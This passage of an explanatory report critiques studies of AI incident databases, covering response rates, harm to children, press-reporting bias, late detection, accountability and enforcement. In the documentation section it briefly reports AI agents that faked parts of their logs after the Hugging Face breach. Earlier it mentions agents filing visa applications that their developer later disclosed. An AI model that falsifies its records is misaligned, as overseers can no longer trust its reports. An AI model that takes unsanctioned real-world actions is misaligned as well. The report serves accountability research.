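| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Payment or market restriction | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

The first row includes newly filed lawsuits and newly opened regulatory inquiries, so it doesn't mean that courts found someone liable in over a third of cases. The payment figure is even lower as a share of all 9,705 entries, at roughly 9–11%, and it also includes measures such as removing an app from a store.

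But the method probably misses many payments, because Popchanovska and colleagues used the first article linked to each incident, and compensation usually comes much later. For example, an article about Megan Garcia's decision to sue Character.AI couldn't have mentioned the settlement in January 2026. The share for denial is probably too low as well, because a company that says nothing rarely makes the news. Popchanovska and colleagues also warn that their labels cover promises and don't show whether anyone kept them.

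They checked the model's work more thoroughly than Mumtaz and colleagues did. A second AI model compared 375 of the extracted statements with the original articles and judged 86.7% of them faithful. Two people then labelled 300 entries without seeing the first model's answers. Of all the labels that either person chose, both chose 66%. The first model's overlap with each person was higher, at 76% and 81%. But the model and the two people saw only the names of the response types, not their definitions, so they could agree and still misapply a category.

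The two studies partly use the same database, yet their results differ widely on similar questions.

| What the researchers looked for | Mumtaz and colleagues | Popchanovska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal or restriction of the system | 57.5% | 19.5–25.2% (all databases) |
| Investigation | 8.5%, combined with signs of responsibility | 42.8% (AI Incident Database) |
| Steps to respond or recover | 7.3% | 30.8% (AI Incident Database) |

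Some of the difference comes from the samples. Mumtaz and colleagues left out deliberate misuse, where police investigations are most common, while Popchanovska and colleagues left out entries with no reported response. The categories also don't match exactly. Keyword searches may misclassify articles too, since "suspended" could describe a worker or a social media account instead of an AI system. Neither set of percentages should be treated as the rate at which organisations investigate or respond to AI incidents.

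### Harm to children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed children or credibly put them at risk. Two researchers coded the incidents by hand and assigned each a primary failure, the one most directly connected to the harm.

| Type of primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
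| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Fault in the model or its technical behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

When the researchers classified a sample of 150 incidents by type of failure, their agreement scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat these results as provisional.

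Jiao and colleagues didn't record which developer or deployer was involved, so their study can't show who was held accountable for the harm. They base their proposal to divide duties between developers and deployers on other research. Their cases do show that the organisation best placed to prevent harm varies. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, pupils used a commercial app to make fake nude images of their female classmates. Safeguards for the app's users would not have protected the girls, who had never used it. At a school near Baltimore in 2025, an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The school or the police could have required a person to check the image first.

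Coding only the most immediate failure also makes developers look less responsible than they may be, because their decisions usually come earlier. Jiao and colleagues coded the Almendralejo case as malicious use, although they note that the app placed no restriction on making images of identifiable children. A regulator who used the 15% figure to argue that developers cause few of these harms would make much the same mistake as an inquiry that looks only at the dispatcher.

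### Why press reports bias the databases

All these studies depend heavily on news coverage. The OECD finds incidents by scanning the media. The AI Incident Database also accepts public submissions and, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, encourages them with a leaderboard. MIT researcher Neil Thompson warned in a slide for NIST's May workshop that "most incidents of harm from AI are not reported!" (Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*).

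The missing incidents probably differ from the recorded ones, which makes their absence matter more. Journalists are more likely to hear about a lawsuit than about an engineer's repair, and they can report a death more easily than a dependence on a chatbot that develops over a year. Jiao and colleagues add that the databases they used rely mostly on sources in English. A newspaper might report the dispatch case only as a story about late ambulances, and then nobody would enter it in an AI database.

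This bias alone could produce the finding that outsiders detect 95% of incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that companies detect 600 of every 1,000 failures and outsiders detect the other 400. If 3% of the first group and 85% of the second become public, a database will contain 18 failures that companies detected and 340 that outsiders detected. Outsiders will then appear to have detected 95% of failures, although companies detected most of them. Mumtaz and colleagues accept that their sample probably has this bias.

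The number of recorded incidents has grown quickly. Jiao and colleagues found that child-related incidents rose sharply from about 2020 and faster still after 2022. The number of entries depends on how much harm occurs and how much of it people report. If 10,000 harmful events occur each year and the share that reaches a database rises from 1% to 3%, the number of entries triples even though the harm stays the same. Public interest in AI surged after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so reporting very likely increased too.

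The totals are also too high because Popchanovska and colleagues didn't remove incidents that appeared in more than one of their databases. Even a real rise in harm may not mean that AI systems are becoming more dangerous to use. If people use a system ten times as often and it causes five times as much harm, each use is half as dangerous as before.

Total harm from AI has probably increased, because more people use it for more important tasks each year, but the incident databases can't show by how much. To measure the increase, researchers would need a fixed group of organisations to report every incident and how much they use AI. They could then compare incidents with use, as road safety agencies compare deaths with miles driven.

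### What the expert reviews can and cannot show

Two expert reviews identify similar problems without relying on press reports. One is a London meeting in the Athens Roundtable series, which brought together 36 experts from 12 countries, including staff from AI companies and government safety institutes. The Future Society, which summarised the meeting, lists ideas that gained notable support but says they don't represent a consensus.

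NIST's November report, IR 8621, covers a workshop NIST held in May. Raunak and Cihon planned the workshop around presentations, a panel and brainstorming sessions. According to a Taiwanese news summary, 商傳媒's *NIST揭AI資安應變缺口 監控與鑑識面臨挑戰* (2026), the report describes significant weaknesses in monitoring, evidence collection, access management and coordination.

Both documents therefore record opinion, not measured performance. Expert opinion is valuable because experts can know about problems that companies never make public. But experts can also repeat one another, and those who work on incident response have some interest in saying that it needs more attention. With more than 400 participants, NIST is less likely to have missed a common concern, but their opinions don't measure how often the problem occurs.

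### Late detection

Late detection is the best documented of the gaps that recur in these sources. The strongest evidence for it comes from companies' own records. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face breach, similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed quickly came to light at other AI firms. Some of the evidence must therefore have existed before anyone looked for it.

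The Athens experts said that incidents surface mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, which fits the 95% figure. That figure covers who found the incidents but not how long they took to find them. A customer might notice a fault within an hour, while a company's own auditors might take a year.

The best counter-evidence comes from research on cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, which implies that automated monitors caught 61.7% of incidents. However, those incidents were service faults, not harmful answers. Hoefer notes that Anthropic also told the government about its agents' visa applications itself, but the public learned of them about five months after the first application.

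The Athens experts added that earlier detection helps only if someone can act on it. A monitor that alerts the vendor on day 2 would save nobody if the ambulance service alone could stop the tool and nobody told the service about the alert.

### Fragmented accountability

The databases provide little evidence on whether responsibility gets lost between companies. Mumtaz and colleagues found that 9.8% of incidents were non-compliant under two or more of their legal frameworks. They interpret this as a sign of poor coordination between organisations, but one company acting alone can violate two frameworks. About 90% of incidents were non-compliant under at most one framework, which hardly supports their description of the failures as "systemic".

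Contracts and court cases provide better evidence, such as the confidentiality terms that prevent companies from seeing each other's data. The Athens experts also argued that it is almost impossible to prove that anyone was at fault when harm results from several companies' decisions, none careless by itself. This is plausible, and the dispatch case could turn out that way if the fault were rare.

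Courts have often had little difficulty finding someone responsible. Popchanovska and colleagues examined cases in which lawyers had filed briefs containing court decisions invented by AI. In New York, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In California, two firms had to pay $31,000 towards the other side's costs. As in the Air Canada case, the organisation or professional who used the AI was held responsible for its mistakes.

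Responsibility was easy to assign in these cases, though, because a lawyer has a clear duty to check a citation and can do so in minutes. A dispatcher can't check a ranking in the same way. The articles also report no penalty for the companies that built the AI tools, so the cases don't show that courts can divide responsibility fairly along a supply chain. The evidence for fragmentation is moderate overall, and strongest where several companies shaped the system and the victim dealt with none of them.

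### Poor documentation

According to the Athens experts, investigators often can't tell which AI system was involved in an incident, how someone had modified it, or where else it is in use. In the dispatch case, 19 other ambulance services might not receive a warning if investigators can't tell where else the system is in use. The NIST report adds that incidents are hard to reproduce when outputs vary, according to 商傳媒.

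Mumtaz and colleagues report that 99.6% of incidents lack evidence of a data protection impact assessment, a study of privacy risks that the GDPR requires before some uses of personal data. This is the most dramatic statistic on documentation, but also one of the weakest. It corresponds to 478 of all 480 incidents, although they considered that the GDPR applied to only 219. Their list of coding rules doesn't mention impact assessments. Companies generally don't have to publish these assessments, and a reporter writing about a faulty chatbot has little reason to ask for one.

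Investigators who gained access to internal records have sometimes learned a great deal from them. Data from the Uber car let the NTSB reconstruct the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second, and researchers who examined the Hugging Face breach could identify agents that had faked parts of their logs. So there is good evidence that outsiders rarely see adequate records, but much less that organisations fail to keep them.

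Some public registers may narrow the gap. US federal agencies publish yearly lists of their AI uses, and the AI Act will require providers to register high-risk systems. The Athens experts pointed out that such documents describe a system as its makers designed it, while harm often results from how people connect and use it. An investigator with legal powers could find out more. In September, Senator Edward Markey proposed a federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and AI risks, according to 商傳媒.

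### Untested plans

The evidence on response plans is the weakest. Mumtaz and colleagues state that 92.7% of incidents lacked one, but their software searched news stories for words about repairs and corrections. It couldn't detect a plan that a company kept internal, or tell whether anyone had practised it. The Athens experts may be right that many organisations have untested plans, but they gave no count. They contrasted these organisations with aviation and nuclear power, where exercises are compulsory.

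*Thought for the week* (Hengesbaugh, 2026) gives the best reason to doubt the broadest version of this claim. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who leads a global data and cybersecurity practice, writes that many organisations have tested their cybersecurity plans in exercises and real attacks, but few have updated them for AI incidents. This is one practitioner's impression, and his clients may be better prepared than most.

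In the dispatch case, a tested cybersecurity plan would still help staff reach a manager at night, call the lawyers and preserve files. It might not cover when to switch off a tool that is running normally but giving bad answers. Participants in the NIST workshop discussed exercises on failures of AI agents, which could test that kind of decision. Nobody can say how common untested plans are until more organisations publish the results of such exercises.

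### Weak enforcement

The lack of evidence of reporting in 82.9% of incidents doesn't show that enforcement is weak. The duty to report wasn't yet in force. Reports to regulators are also often confidential, as they are in California, so a database built from news stories could miss them even if every company obeyed the law.

Mumtaz and colleagues also conclude that binding duties with penalties seem to work better than voluntary ones, but their data don't support this. By their measure, 48.8% of incidents showed high alignment with the voluntary NIST framework, while only 3.7% of incidents under the legally binding GDPR showed compliance. The keyword lists differ too much for a fair comparison between the two.

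The Athens experts identified a more convincing problem, which is that government AI safety institutes understand the technology but can't order a company to do anything, while regulators with legal powers often lack the expertise. Giving the institutes enforcement powers could make matters worse, because companies voluntarily let them test unreleased models and might stop.

Regulators can still act quickly when they already have a suitable power. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, Italy's data protection authority temporarily limited OpenAI's use of Italians' data and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, corrected several violations and resumed the service that spring. The authority used general data protection law, much as California used its permit rules against Cruise.

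A Norwegian complaint under the same European law is a less encouraging example. ChatGPT had falsely stated that a man had murdered two of his sons. The digital rights group noyb complained to the Norwegian authority on his behalf, arguing that OpenAI had broken the rules on accurate personal data. The articles that Popchanovska and colleagues used report no decision or fine, though they may predate one.

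The Future Society recommends formal channels for regulators to draw on the institutes' expertise. If a regulator had to decide whether the dispatch tool was safe to restart, an institute could help it design the tests. The rules could bar the institute from sharing what companies had shown it in confidence, to protect its access to unreleased models.
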